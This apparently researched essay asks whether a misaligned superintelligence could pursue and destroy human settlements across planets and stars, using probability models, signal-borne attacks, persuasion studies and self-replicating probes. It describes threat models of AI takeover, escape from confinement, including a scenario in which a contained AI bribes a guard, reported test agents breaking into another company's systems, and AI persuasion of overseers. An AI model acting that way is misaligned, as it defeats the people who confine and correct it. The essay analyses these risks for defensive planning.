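# Whether a misaligned AI could destroy a civilisation spread over many worlds, and what that means for the value of settling space

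## The question, its terms and the argument

Space settlement means founding permanent human communities beyond Earth. People have argued for it on grounds of science, profit, adventure and safety. The safety argument is that a disaster that could wipe out a species living on one planet probably could not wipe out a species living on several. Artificial intelligence complicates this argument because some researchers fear a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. If such an AI were also a superintelligence, meaning one that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science, engineering and strategy, it might be able to follow people to any world they settled. In that case, neither the number of worlds nor the distance between them would protect anyone.

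A well-known version of this objection comes from a 2012 conversation between Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Ego, fear and money*, their New York Times account of the AI industry's rise. Over lunch at SpaceX's headquarters, Musk said he planned to colonise Mars as an escape from overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed the settlers to Mars and killed them there too. Musk had not thought of that and had no reply. Soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind to be closer to the people making the technology.

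Metz and colleagues spoke to more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs for their piece, but they paraphrase the exchange, and Gizmodo called it a retelling when passing the story on. Nolan relayed it for Business Insider in *DeepMind's boss joins Bill Gates, Werner Herzog, and many others*, and neither Musk nor Hassabis immediately answered her request for comment. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, quotes Hassabis directly about the visit and tells it differently. In his version Musk gives a world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation as his reasons for going to Mars, Hassabis tells him to add artificial intelligence to the list, and Musk sits silent for almost a minute before deciding that Hassabis might be right. This version doesn't mention AI following people to Mars. The two accounts also disagree about the year Musk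 quarrelled over AI with Larry Page of Google (2015 for Metz and colleagues, 2013 for Isaacson), so the details of both deserve some caution.

The discrepancy matters because a threat from AI to Earth is a reason to hurry to Mars, unless the AI could reach Mars too. Musk seems to have continued to see AI at least partly as a reason to hurry. In the spring of 2023, Isaacson heard him speculate about the time left to build a colony on Mars before an AI apocalypse destroyed civilisation on Earth, and Musk told him that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing".

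### The insurance case

In Fox News' *Mars is life insurance for life collectively, says Elon Musk*, Musk argues that life will eventually need more than one planet because the sun will one day incinerate the Earth. SpaceX makes a longer case in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. The company argues that confinement to one planet exposes humanity to threats it can neither predict nor control, and that moving beyond Earth would bring "species-level redundancy". It adds, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." Condon (2026), in *‘We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs’*, reported that Musk will receive part of his pay, in shares, only if there is a permanent colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants.

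The case for settling space rests on a view about what humanity could lose. Elon Musk told the World Economic Forum in January that life and consciousness might exist only on Earth, and that people must therefore do everything possible to preserve them, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*. Bill Gates thinks the money would do more good if it were spent on vaccines, according to Nolan, and the historian Rebecca Charbonneau, whom Rogelberg cites, objects that such survivalist reasoning can justify technological escalation whatever the consequences. The AI objection is narrower. Those who raise it agree that survival is worth a great deal, but deny that settling more planets would protect humanity from a misaligned AI.

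Musk's own condition for this insurance is demanding. He told Fox News that Mars must be able to keep growing "if the resupply ships from Earth stop coming for any reason", and that if it still needs the ships, "we have not created life insurance". A self-sufficient settlement is a community off Earth that could survive and grow if all supply from elsewhere stopped. None exists. In February 2026 Musk moved the nearer-term goal from Mars to the Moon. SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) reports his reasoning that SpaceX can launch to the Moon every ten days but to Mars only every 26 months, so it could learn faster on the Moon and might have a self-growing city there in under ten years, compared with more than twenty for Mars.

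The change of plan gives up some distance for speed. Musk had earlier preferred Mars because it was far away. He argued, as Digital Trends reported, that a base on Mars was more likely than one on the Moon to survive a third world war. That reasoning is sensible for a war on Earth, but a pursuing superintelligence might not find Mars noticeably harder to reach than the Moon. SpaceX doesn't address this possibility in the passage of the prospectus that makes the insurance case. It mentions AI there as something that can speed up exploration and that needs more energy than Earth can easily supply.

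### Ord's claim about correlation

Settling other planets insures against asteroids because each asteroid strikes only one planet, and a strike on Earth does not make a strike on Mars more likely. Insurers call such risks uncorrelated. They avoid selling all their policies on one flood plain because a flood that damages one house there is more likely to damage the others. In this report, a correlated risk is one that is more likely to strike other settlements if it strikes one.

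The philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea to space settlement in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage. Ord says that risks such as disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are partly correlated across planets, meaning that a planet is somewhat more likely to suffer them if another planet already has. He says that a few others, such as misaligned AI and vacuum collapse, are "almost completely correlated" and that "if they affect one planet, they will likely affect all". He concludes that settling space would not be enough to eliminate existential risk.

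Ord's two examples, vacuum collapse and misaligned AI, would spread in different ways. Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical event in which space itself drops into a state of lower energy at one point, and the new state expands from there as a bubble at close to the speed of light. Everything the bubble meets ceases to exist in its present form. If physics allows such a bubble at all, its spread needs no further explanation. A misaligned AI would have to travel to other worlds, prevail when it arrived, and have goals that made the trip worthwhile, and any of these conditions could fail. Ord's claim about vacuum collapse therefore follows almost from the definition, but his claim about AI needs an argument, and he does not supply one in the quoted passage. *Space settlement and the time of perils* accepts the claim about the vacuum but disputes the claim about AI, roughly because a transmission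 needs somebody to receive it and some settlements would refuse to listen.

### Terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. If an AI took every star in the galaxy and confined the last surviving settlement to a sealed habitat forever, people would still exist, but most of humanity's potential would be lost. Showing that some settlers would survive an AI takeover is therefore not enough to show that settling space would prevent an existential catastrophe.

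Multiplanetary security is the reduction in existential risk that comes from having self-sufficient settlements on more than one world. A commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* thinks self-sufficiency is too strict a requirement for the near future. They argue that a colony that could outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic on Earth, and then send people back, would make civilisation more robust even if it could not survive indefinitely without Earth. That seems right for temporary disasters, but such a colony would not help against an adversary that took and kept control of Earth.

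A galaxy-wide risk, which forum writers call a "galactic x-risk", is an event that starts in one place and could destroy a civilisation of any size. Vacuum collapse would be one if it is possible. The claim at issue is that misaligned AI is another.

The remaining terms describe pursuit. A self-replicating probe, also called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them onward, so one launch can lead to many arrivals. A head start is the time between a settlement ship's departure and the launch of whatever pursues it. The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount spent on defence. If an attacker must spend a billion to overcome a million spent on defence, the balance favours defence. The event horizon is the distance beyond which a signal sent now can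 never arrive, because space is expanding. It lies billions of light-years away, so it does not protect settlers on Mars or around the nearer stars.

### Distances

"Many worlds" can mean a few domed settlements in one solar system or a civilisation across a hundred billion stars, and the argument is quite different at each scale.

| Distance from Earth | One-way signal | Present-day spacecraft |
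|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2 days |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes, depending on the planets' positions | 6 months, with a launch window every 26 months |
| Pluto | 4 to 7 hours | about 9½ years |
| Nearest star (Proxima Centauri) | 4.2 years | about 75,000 years |
| A distance equal to the galaxy's width | about 100,000 years | about 1.8 billion years |

The travel times for the Moon and Mars are Musk's, as SpacePolicyOnline reports them. The time for Pluto is how long NASA's New Horizons probe took to get there, and it flew past without stopping. The times for the stars are based on the speed of Voyager 1, about 17 kilometres a second, though no craft is making either journey.

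Distance within the solar system would delay a misaligned AI very little. Even with today's rockets, a machine could within about a decade reach the outermost places where anyone has proposed to live. A commenter under *Space settlement and the time of perils* makes this point about Pluto. Travelling to the nearest star would take nearly eight thousand times as long. Remoteness alone could therefore protect only settlements around other stars, and those are a long way in the future.

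Signals also travel far faster than ships. Light is about 18,000 times as fast as Voyager 1, so a settlement ship travelling at Voyager's speed with a head start of a hundred years would be only two light-days away, and a transmission from home would reach it in about two days. The difference in speed helps a defender in one respect, because news that Earth has fallen travels at the speed of light and would arrive before any attacking ship, though not before an attacking signal sent at the same moment.

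### The premises

Hassabis's remark at lunch packs several claims into a few words. Spelled out, they concern a misaligned superintelligence that has already taken control of the world where it began:

1. The AI can get itself or its machines to every settlement.
2. It wins where it arrives.
3. No settlement can outrun it or hide from it.
4. It has a reason to go after all of them.

If all four hold, the chance of total loss does not fall towards zero as people add settlements.

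The first premise covers two means of travel. The AI could transmit itself as data, which requires a computer at the destination and someone or something willing to run what arrives, or it could send hardware. The objection that a transmission needs a recipient applies only to data, as a commenter pointed out in reply to *Space settlement and the time of perils*, because a killer probe can land without anyone's permission. Such a probe should also be much easier to send across a great distance than a colony of living people.

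An AI that reached a settlement would still have to defeat it. The same commenter and the post's writer disagree about how hard that would be, though both could be right about different settlements. The commenter expects it to be easy, because every other planet in the solar system is less habitable than Earth and the people there would depend on fragile equipment. The writer expects it to be hard, because an attacker has to project force over an immense distance against defenders who may see it coming.

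The third premise is separate from the first, because an AI could have excellent ships and still not know where to send them. The first premise concerns whether the AI can reach a settlement at a known location. The third concerns settlers whose location is unknown, because they left early and kept moving or because they concealed where they stopped.

The fourth premise is the one people most often leave unstated. An AI could have many goals that its makers would reject without having any particular interest in exterminating people, and the commenter who argued for the killer probe also doubts that most misaligned AIs would bother to hunt down tiny groups of survivors. He or another participant (the thread gives little to tell them apart) adds that the same doubt applies to Earth. An AI that leaves a small colony on Pluto alone might also leave the isolated people of North Sentinel Island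 alone, while an AI that wants all available matter for computing would spare neither. So a person who already believes that AI could cause extinction on one planet has probably accepted some motive that extends beyond that planet.

The words "every", "no" and "all" make the premises stronger than they look at first reading. An AI that overran 999 settlements out of a thousand would have caused an unprecedented catastrophe, but not human extinction. A defender of space settlement therefore needs only one exception. The person making the objection, however, does not have to prove any premise for certain, only that all four might be true together.

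If *a* is the chance that a misaligned superintelligence takes over some settled world, the chance of losing everything this way is *a* multiplied by the probability of each of the four premises, given the takeover and the premises before it. About 41% of takeovers become total if each of those four probabilities is 0.8, and about 6% if each is 0.5. With *a* at 10%, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic (published estimates of AI risk differ widely), the chance of losing everything is 4.1% or 0.6%. Moderate doubts about each premise therefore reduce the danger considerably, but the danger is negligible only if we are nearly certain that some premise fails.

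### What "arbitrarily large" claims

People who consider misaligned AI a galaxy-wide risk often say that it could destroy an arbitrarily large civilisation. This claim has a trivial reading and an interesting one. The trivial reading is that there is some chance of losing every settlement, however many there are. This is also true of asteroids, since a thousand planets could each suffer a fatal impact in the same year, but the chance is extremely small and shrinks with every additional planet.

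The interesting reading reverses the order of the quantifiers, so that there is a fixed floor *c* > 0 and, for any number of settlements *n*, the chance of losing all of them is at least *c*, or P(all *n* fail) ≥ *c*. Losing every settlement could still be unlikely, since *c* might be one in ten thousand. But past some point, adding worlds would no longer make people much safer.

A floor on the risk matters most to those who care about the very long run. *Space settlement and the time of perils* answers the philosopher David Thorstad, who has argued that if total existential risk stays high, work against any single risk is worth less than its advocates suppose, because something else will destroy civilisation before long. His opponents reply that the present may be a "time of perils", after which risk drops sharply, and they sometimes give space settlement as the reason. If the shared risk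 stayed at 5% in every century, civilisation would have about a 60% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 0.6% chance of lasting ten thousand, however many planets it had settled. The long future they hope for therefore requires the shared risk to fall over time.

### Three ways to fail together

Settlements might all fail by coincidence. For example, a pandemic could kill everyone on Earth, and an unrelated fault in the air supply could kill everyone on Mars in the same century. Having more settlements protects well against this, because each additional one would also have to fail independently.

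They might also fail from a common cause. Suppose every settlement runs the same AI system to manage its power and air, and the system has a flaw in its goals that shows only once it is strong enough to act. It could then attack the settlers in forty places without travelling between them. Distance would not protect the settlements, because each one brought the system with it. Parts of this scenario resemble current plans. SpaceX builds rockets and owns the AI developer xAI. It expects to begin placing AI computing satellites in orbit as early as 2028, and it wants a presence on the Moon partly to expand AI computing. Nothing in the filing commits a future Mars city to one company's AI, but settlements that buy their transport, communications and software from the same firm would probably share any flaws in the software. Using a variety of AI systems would protect against this, as would having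 a few communities that do without advanced AI.

Alternatively, the disaster might spread from one settlement to the next, as Hassabis had in mind and the four premises describe. The protections in this case are remoteness, silence, concealment and defence. The settlements' independence before the attack gives them little protection if none of them can resist it.

A single AI catastrophe could involve both a common cause and spread, for instance if the same system already controlled most settlements and then sent machines to the rest. The distinction still matters because the common-cause route does not depend on premises 1 and 3. Proof that no AI could cross interplanetary space would rule out spread but would not reduce the danger from a shared flaw.

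### The floor formula

A simple model separates coincidence from everything else. Let *p* be each settlement's own risk, the chance that it perishes over some period for reasons peculiar to itself. Let *c* be the shared risk, the chance that something destroys every settlement at once or in sequence, whether by common cause or by spread. Then

P(all *n* fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*

The shared disaster happens with probability *c*, and then the number of settlements makes no difference. With probability 1 − *c* it does not happen, and humanity dies out only if all *n* settlements fail separately, which has probability *pⁿ*.

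If *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.05, the total risk with one settlement is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14.5%. With two it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. With three it is 5.1%, and adding more settlements cannot bring it below 5%. The table gives the same calculation for other values of *c*, with *p* kept at 0.1.

| Shared risk *c* | One settlement | Two | Three | Limit as *n* grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
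| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 10.5% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 5% |
| 30% | 37% | 30.7% | 30.1% | 30% |

A second settlement is worth having in every row. At *c* = 5% it removes well over half of the total risk, so a person can fully accept Ord's claim about AI and still want a city on Mars. The third settlement adds little and the tenth almost nothing, except where *c* is close to zero. Settlement can remove a smaller share of the risk as *c* rises. At 30%, the second world lowers the total from 37% to just under 31%, which leaves most of the risk to be addressed by work on AI safety.

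The model gives every settlement the same *p*, although a young colony on Mars would surely be more fragile than Earth. It also treats *c* as fixed, but each new settlement might be another place for a disaster to start, as a commenter under *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues. More interestingly, a believer in space settlement can reasonably ask why *c* should be a constant at all, when the rest of the risk shrinks as *n* grows.

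Suppose a superintelligence has taken Earth and pursues the other settlements, each of which has an independent 1% chance of escaping through good defences, good hiding or luck. With ten settlements, the AI catches them all about 90% of the time. With a hundred it does so 37% of the time, and with a thousand about once in 23,000 attempts. The probability keeps falling towards zero as settlements are added. *Space settlement and the time of perils* in effect makes this argument. It expects most settlements to remain vulnerable, but points out that if there are enough of them, the minority that survive would be enough for a big long-term future.

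The calculation assumes that each settlement's chance of escape is independent of the others', and there is good reason to doubt this. All the settlements would face the same attacker. Whether a well-prepared world can hold off a superintelligence depends on the offence-defence balance at the limits of technology, which is presumably the same around every star. Whether anyone can hide depends on how much an advanced telescope can see, which is also the same everywhere. If these factors favour the attacker, even a thousand settlements would all fall for the same reason.

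Nobody knows the answers, so it makes sense to spread one's belief over the possibilities. Suppose a person gives even odds to two hypotheses: that no settlement can ever escape, and that each has an independent 1% chance of escaping. The probability that a pursuing AI destroys all *n* settlements is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ. This is 95% for ten settlements and barely over 50% for five hundred. Adding more settlements can't bring it below 50%, which is the person's credence that the premises hold without exception. That credence multiplied by the probability of an AI takeover, plus the risk from any flaw that all settlements share, gives *c*.

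The dispute is over the size of *c*, and partly over facts that adding more settlements would not change: what signals and ships can do, what defenders can stop, and what a misaligned AI would want.

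## Whether a misaligned AI could spread by signal alone

A misaligned AI that controlled Earth could reach Mars within minutes if it travelled as data. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, a forum post, argues that an AI from Earth would also spread faster between stars by sending signals that let other civilisations download it than by ship. There may be no aliens to receive those signals, but human settlers would already have antennas pointed at Earth.

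The signal might carry the AI itself, a smaller program that sabotages whatever runs it, or text meant to persuade whoever reads it. These differ greatly in size. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI takes up one terabyte. A link of 100 megabits a second would carry it in about 22 hours, and a link of one megabit a second in about three months. At one kilobit a second it would take roughly 250 years. A settlement could therefore keep out a very large program by keeping its link slow. But even a link of one kilobit a second could carry about 1.8 million words a day, and sabotage programs can be tiny.

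### What the far end has to supply

An attack by signal needs an active receiver, hardware that can run what arrives, and a person or program that acts on it. An early settlement would probably have all three. It would listen to Earth constantly for medical advice, engineering help and news of relatives. Computers would control its air, water and power. A few thousand people cannot include a specialist in everything, so they would probably rely on AI systems for much of their expertise, and those systems and their hardware would most likely come from Earth. The settlement's software might also install updates automatically, as much software does today.

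The usual protection for updates is a digital signature, a mathematical stamp that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Signatures keep out strangers but would not keep out an AI that controlled Earth, because the keys would be on Earth too, and everything the AI sent would carry a valid signature. Settlers could hold some of the keys themselves and approve each update only after reading the code, but a young colony might not have enough programmers to do that.

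Of these conditions, hardware is the most likely to be missing at first, because a small base may not have enough computers to run a superintelligence. That would stop the AI from setting itself up there, but it wouldn't save the people, since a much simpler program could shut off their air supply.

Musk's test for self-sufficiency is whether a city would survive if supply ships stopped coming. A city that grows its own food and smelts its own metal could pass this test and still install code from Earth every week.

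### Cutting contact

Matthew Rendall's argument in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, his April 2024 reply to Thorstad, depends on a minority of settlements refusing outside communication. He argues that some groups would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and that some might leave with the explicit aim of preserving humanity. He expects many such groups to isolate themselves deliberately, partly from fear of this danger, and to work hard at preventing contact. Others might give up modern technology or lose it in a disaster. For the nearer future, he imagines ten settlements within the solar system and sees a reasonable chance that at least some would ban communication and enforce the ban effectively. He thinks these settlements would be immune to anything that spreads as information, though a machine could still reach them physically.

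He also concedes that some people would evade the ban. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be extremely good at tricking people into tuning in.

Signals would be easier to block on Mars than the radio comparison suggests, because listeners in those countries lived across whole continents and owned their own sets. Settlers would live in sealed habitats, probably under metal or soil that blocks radio, and anyone who wanted a secret antenna outside would need a spacesuit and an airlock to put it up. But one listener with access to the right computer might be enough for the AI to spread, while a government that failed to block a broadcast lost some of its hold on public opinion.

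The ban must be tight because small individual risks add up across a settlement. Suppose each of a settlement's 10,000 people has a one-in-a-million chance per year of receiving a forbidden message and acting on it successfully. The settlement then has about a 1% chance of a breach each year. The table shows how different annual rates accumulate over time, if breaches happen independently.

| Yearly chance of a breach | One settlement still sealed after 100 years | At least one of ten after 100 years | At least one of ten after 1,000 years |
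|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 0.03% | practically zero |
| 1% | 37% | 99% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 90% | nearly 100% | 99% |

At a 1% leak rate, ten settlements are plenty for a century but nearly useless for a millennium. People would need about 16,000 settlements at that rate for even odds that at least one stays sealed for a thousand years. If the rate were cut to 0.1%, ten settlements would give better than even odds. The long periods matter because an AI that holds Earth could keep transmitting indefinitely with little effort.

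Breaches may well not be independent, since a trick that works on one settlement might work on the next. But a sealed world sends no replies, so the sender would have trouble learning which tricks work.

Large settlements are a problem for Rendall's argument. At the same rate per person, a city of a million would have about a 63% chance of a breach each year. But a larger population also makes it easier to do without Earth, so the settlements best able to survive isolation may be the least able to enforce it, unless they guard their computers as well as their radios. Guarding the computers might be easier, because a person with a hidden receiver would still need access to an important computer, and a settlement could run its life support on simple controllers that accept no new code. People who chose isolation would also be much less tempted to break it than the average citizen of a dictatorship,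 though their grandchildren would not have made that choice.

It is more doubtful that a young settlement could do any of this. Kai Williams, commenting on Rendall's post, thinks that people could live on another planet only with technology at or above the present level, barring extraordinary luck, and that settlements might depend on Earth for manufactured goods for some time. This rules out the return to Neolithic life almost everywhere, including Mars, where nobody could farm with stone tools. Settlers there could give up advanced AI, and perhaps computer networks, but they would still need pumps and airlocks. Another commenter replies that living off Earth gives people a strong incentive to develop whatever technology self-sufficiency requires. That is reasonable, but a settlement would become self-sufficient only some decades after its founding.

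The settlers also could not safely wait for a warning before cutting the link to Earth. A hostile signal could arrive at the same time as news of a takeover, or an AI might hide its takeover and keep sending ordinary updates. To be fully protected, a settlement would have to give up Earth's science, medicine and software while Earth was still friendly, perhaps for generations, even though the danger might never come.

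Isolation also conflicts with another reason for having a backup. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) proposes that early settlements keep a store of Earth's cultural, scientific and technological records, including information about the events leading up to a disaster. Such an archive has to keep receiving data right up to the disaster, when that data would be most dangerous. Storing data is much safer than running it, so the archive could save everything without opening it, but somebody will eventually want to read it.

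Less demanding precautions would give partial protection. A settlement could hold every update for two years before installing it, and discard any still waiting if an AI took over Earth in the meantime. This would work against a takeover that became obvious within two years, but not against an AI that stayed hidden for longer. The settlers could instead keep reading messages from Earth but refuse to run any code, which would work only if someone can safely read a message from a superintelligence.

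### Reading a message without running it

The most direct treatment of that question is a paper about aliens, *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), by Michael Hippke, an astronomer at Sonneberg Observatory in Germany, and John Learned, a physicist at the University of Hawaii. Hippke and Learned consider what would happen if astronomers received a long and complicated message from another civilisation. They point out that eradicating humanity with a malicious message would take fewer resources than sending a fleet of battleships.

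They treat simple messages as technically harmless. If the bits encode a picture, people can print it and study it on paper, and any harm would have to come from what it means. Longer messages are riskier because, although people could in principle work through any message by hand, large diagrams, equations and algorithms in practice call for a computer. Even TeX, which mathematicians use to typeset formulas, is a full programming language, so a document written in it is code and could contain a virus. A sender might also compress the message to save time, and the instructions for unpacking it would then be a program with perhaps billions of steps, too many for anyone to carry out by hand.

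Earlier writers had suggested analysing such messages on quarantined machines. Hippke and Learned respond with a hypothetical story about one such message. In it, the senders say that they are friends and that they have attached their galactic library, an AI that will learn the reader's language and answer questions. A small government group decides to run the AI in secret on a computer on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. The AI offers a cure for cancer and asks for 10% more computing capacity. The cure might consist of blueprints for tiny robots that nobody understands. One night the AI tells a guard that it can save his dying daughter if he does something small in return. Word leaks out, a movement forms to free the AI on religious or philosophical grounds, and an elected government may face a majority that wants it released. Hippke and Learned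 conclude that the AI will eventually get out, because there is some chance of escape in every period.

That last step assumes that the yearly chance of escape never falls and that the machine is never destroyed. A fixed 1% chance each year does add up to near certainty over several centuries. But if the keepers learn from experience and the chance halves every year, the total stays below 2%. They could also destroy the machine after ten years, which at 1% a year would leave about a 10% risk. The argument does show that nobody can promise complete safety, which is what the title claims, but a settlement deciding whether to read a message needs to know how large the risk is. Hippke and Learned give no figure, but they say that the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives.

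The scenario also requires keepers who are curious enough to run the program, who talk to it, and who are willing to trade. Hippke and Learned acknowledge that they must assume conversation, because without it there would be no reason to run the experiment. They rely on earlier work about confined AI to argue that the AI could persuade its keepers to release it, and add no test of their own. Vice pointed out that the paper had not been peer reviewed when they posted it. *Beyond the Beacon* (2026), which examines how states and companies would compete after such a discovery, still credits Hippke and Learned with the strongest form of the argument that a message might carry technical hazards.

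Most of the differences between a signal from aliens and one sent from Earth to a neighbouring human world favour the attacker. An alien sender would have to teach its readers a language and explain how to build or program a machine that could run its code. An AI on Earth would already know the settlers' languages, their file formats and every model of computer they had imported, and it might know their names. Aliens could appeal to curiosity by offering a library, but an AI on Earth could also send the design for a replacement valve to people whose air depended on it, or a message in a mother's voice. *Beyond the Beacon* also predicts that people would rely heavily on machine learning to decode a rich signal. Settlers wouldn't need to decode English, but they would probably use AI to screen incoming messages, and the attacker could target that AI.

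The settlers would have two advantages over the recipients Hippke and Learned consider. The first is that they could contain a message more easily. Hippke and Learned regard containment as impossible if a message arrives repeatedly and amateurs can pick it up, as many on Earth could. A small settlement might have three dishes and know who works at each. The second advantage is knowledge of the sender. Hippke and Learned favour reading a message because hostile aliens are probably rare. Settlers who knew that a misaligned AI had taken Earth would have to assume that the next message was hostile, and by the same weighing of risk against benefit they should not open it. This advantage depends on their learning of the takeover. *Warning Aliens* suggests using Earth's transmitters, while people still control them, to tell any listeners that later signals may be dangerous. It would be far easier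 to warn settlers before they left and agree with them on when to stop listening.

### What persuasion could do

If settlers accept only plain text and printable pictures, an attacker cannot get a program in directly and must persuade somebody to let it in. There is now good evidence about how well AI persuades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again.

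The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them and still trailed by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, persuaders tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

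The AI's advantage depended on the length and speed of its replies, which bears directly on settlers. An unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while coached debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across all groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were largely unable to spot the false ones.

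The experiment doesn't show that the delay between planets would protect a settlement. A question and answer between Earth and Mars takes between about 6 and 44 minutes, but the experiment shortened the messages and slowed them down at the same time, so it cannot show what effect long messages with long gaps would have. The number of claims was important, which suggests that length matters. The evidence therefore supports a strict word limit better than a delay. At the nearest star, a question and reply would take more than eight years, so a settlement there could have no real conversation with the AI unless somebody had already let it run locally.

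The AI's persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading would help a settlement whose rules forbade acting on any message from Earth until six months after reading it, but not if an attacker needed somebody to press a button just once, on the day they were persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues also do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

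None of this comes close to showing that an AI could talk a wary settler into betraying a colony. The participants were paid volunteers with no particular reason to be suspicious, and they were giving up only opinions and small sums of money. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, so a warning label would not be much of a defence. However, "this comes from the thing that killed everyone on Earth" is a stronger label than any that researchers have tried. The systems they tested were also far short of superintelligence. The results therefore make it more likely that a superintelligence could persuade people who keep talking to it, but they don't show how much more persuasive than today's systems it could become, and they are not evidence that it could make people listen. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge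 that persuasive skill does not bring unlimited reach, which is essentially Rendall's point about recipients.

In July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI broke out into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and coordinated the attack over several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attack is a reason to doubt that a settlement is isolated just because its engineers configured it to be. But the agents travelled over networks that people had already built and left running, so the attack is not evidence that software can cross a gap where no link exists. To isolate itself, a settlement would have to find every such link, including any relay satellite that still forwards data and any forgotten maintenance channel that a supplier installed.

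## Whether it could send machines to every settlement, and how fast

Cutting every link to Earth would stop signals but not spacecraft. An AI that controlled Earth could build spacecraft one at a time, as people do now, and that would be enough to reach a handful of towns on the Moon and Mars. To reach settlements around thousands or billions of stars, it would probably need self-replicating probes. Nobody has built one, so the evidence consists of engineering estimates and a few physical limits.

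### How a self-replicating probe works

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives a detailed design for travel between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wanted to know whether aliens could have reached our galaxy from others, so they asked how people might one day reach other galaxies from ours. They assume that people will eventually do deliberately anything that nature can do, and that people can automate any task they can perform. On these assumptions, people would develop both artificial intelligence and machines that copy themselves over a few millennia.

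Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching each probe with a coilgun, a long barrel lined with electromagnets, instead of a rocket, which is very wasteful because it has to accelerate its own fuel. The coilgun brings the probe to full speed, and the probe coasts from there. It can lie inert for most of the trip, so a longer voyage requires little more than extra time. The main danger during the cruise is dust. At 99% of the speed of light (0.99*c*), a grain weighing about a millionth of a milligram strikes with the energy of a grenade.

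Braking is harder than launching because there is no coilgun at the destination. A probe might slow down by dragging a magnetic sail through the galaxy's magnetic field or by swinging past stars, but Armstrong and Sandberg cautiously assume that it carries a rocket. After slowing down, the probe lands on an asteroid, spreads solar collectors and extracts materials from the rock. It uses these to build tools and factories, then copies of itself, and finally a launcher to send the copies onward.

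Copying the probes would take much less time than sending them across the galaxy. Starting from one probe, 38 doublings would produce about 275 billion, more than one for each of the roughly 250 billion stars in the Milky Way. In 1980 Robert Freitas published a design for a probe that would need 500 years to reproduce, mostly because it collected fuel slowly. At that rate, 38 doublings would take 19,000 years, while crossing the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light would take about a million.

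Copying would limit the speed of expansion only if the probes moved in short hops and stopped to reproduce at every star. A hop of ten light-years at 0.1*c* takes 100 years, and adding Freitas's figure of 500 years for copying after each hop would slow the advance to less than 0.02*c*. Armstrong and Sandberg avoid this delay by aiming probes directly at distant targets from a few well-supplied bases. Two or three generations of probes are then enough to reach nearly every star, and travel takes up almost all the time.

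### What a probe would weigh and cost

"Eternity in Six Hours" gives the self-copying part of its main design a mass of 30 grams. The estimate starts from a one-gram acorn, which can build a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns, and adds mass for an AI and manipulator arms. The paper keeps Freitas's 500 tonnes as an upper limit. The real figure could lie almost anywhere between the two, and the energy needed to launch the machines depends heavily on it.

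It also depends on speed, because a faster probe needs more braking fuel. If *m₀* is the probe's mass before braking and *m₁* its mass afterwards, then

*m₀*/*m₁* = exp(artanh(*v*/*c*)/*k*)

where *k* is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust as a fraction of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg put *k* at about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. The function artanh is nearly equal to *v*/*c* at low speeds and grows without limit as *v* approaches *c*. The exponential makes the fuel bill explode. A fission rocket would need a million times the final mass to stop from 0.5*c*.

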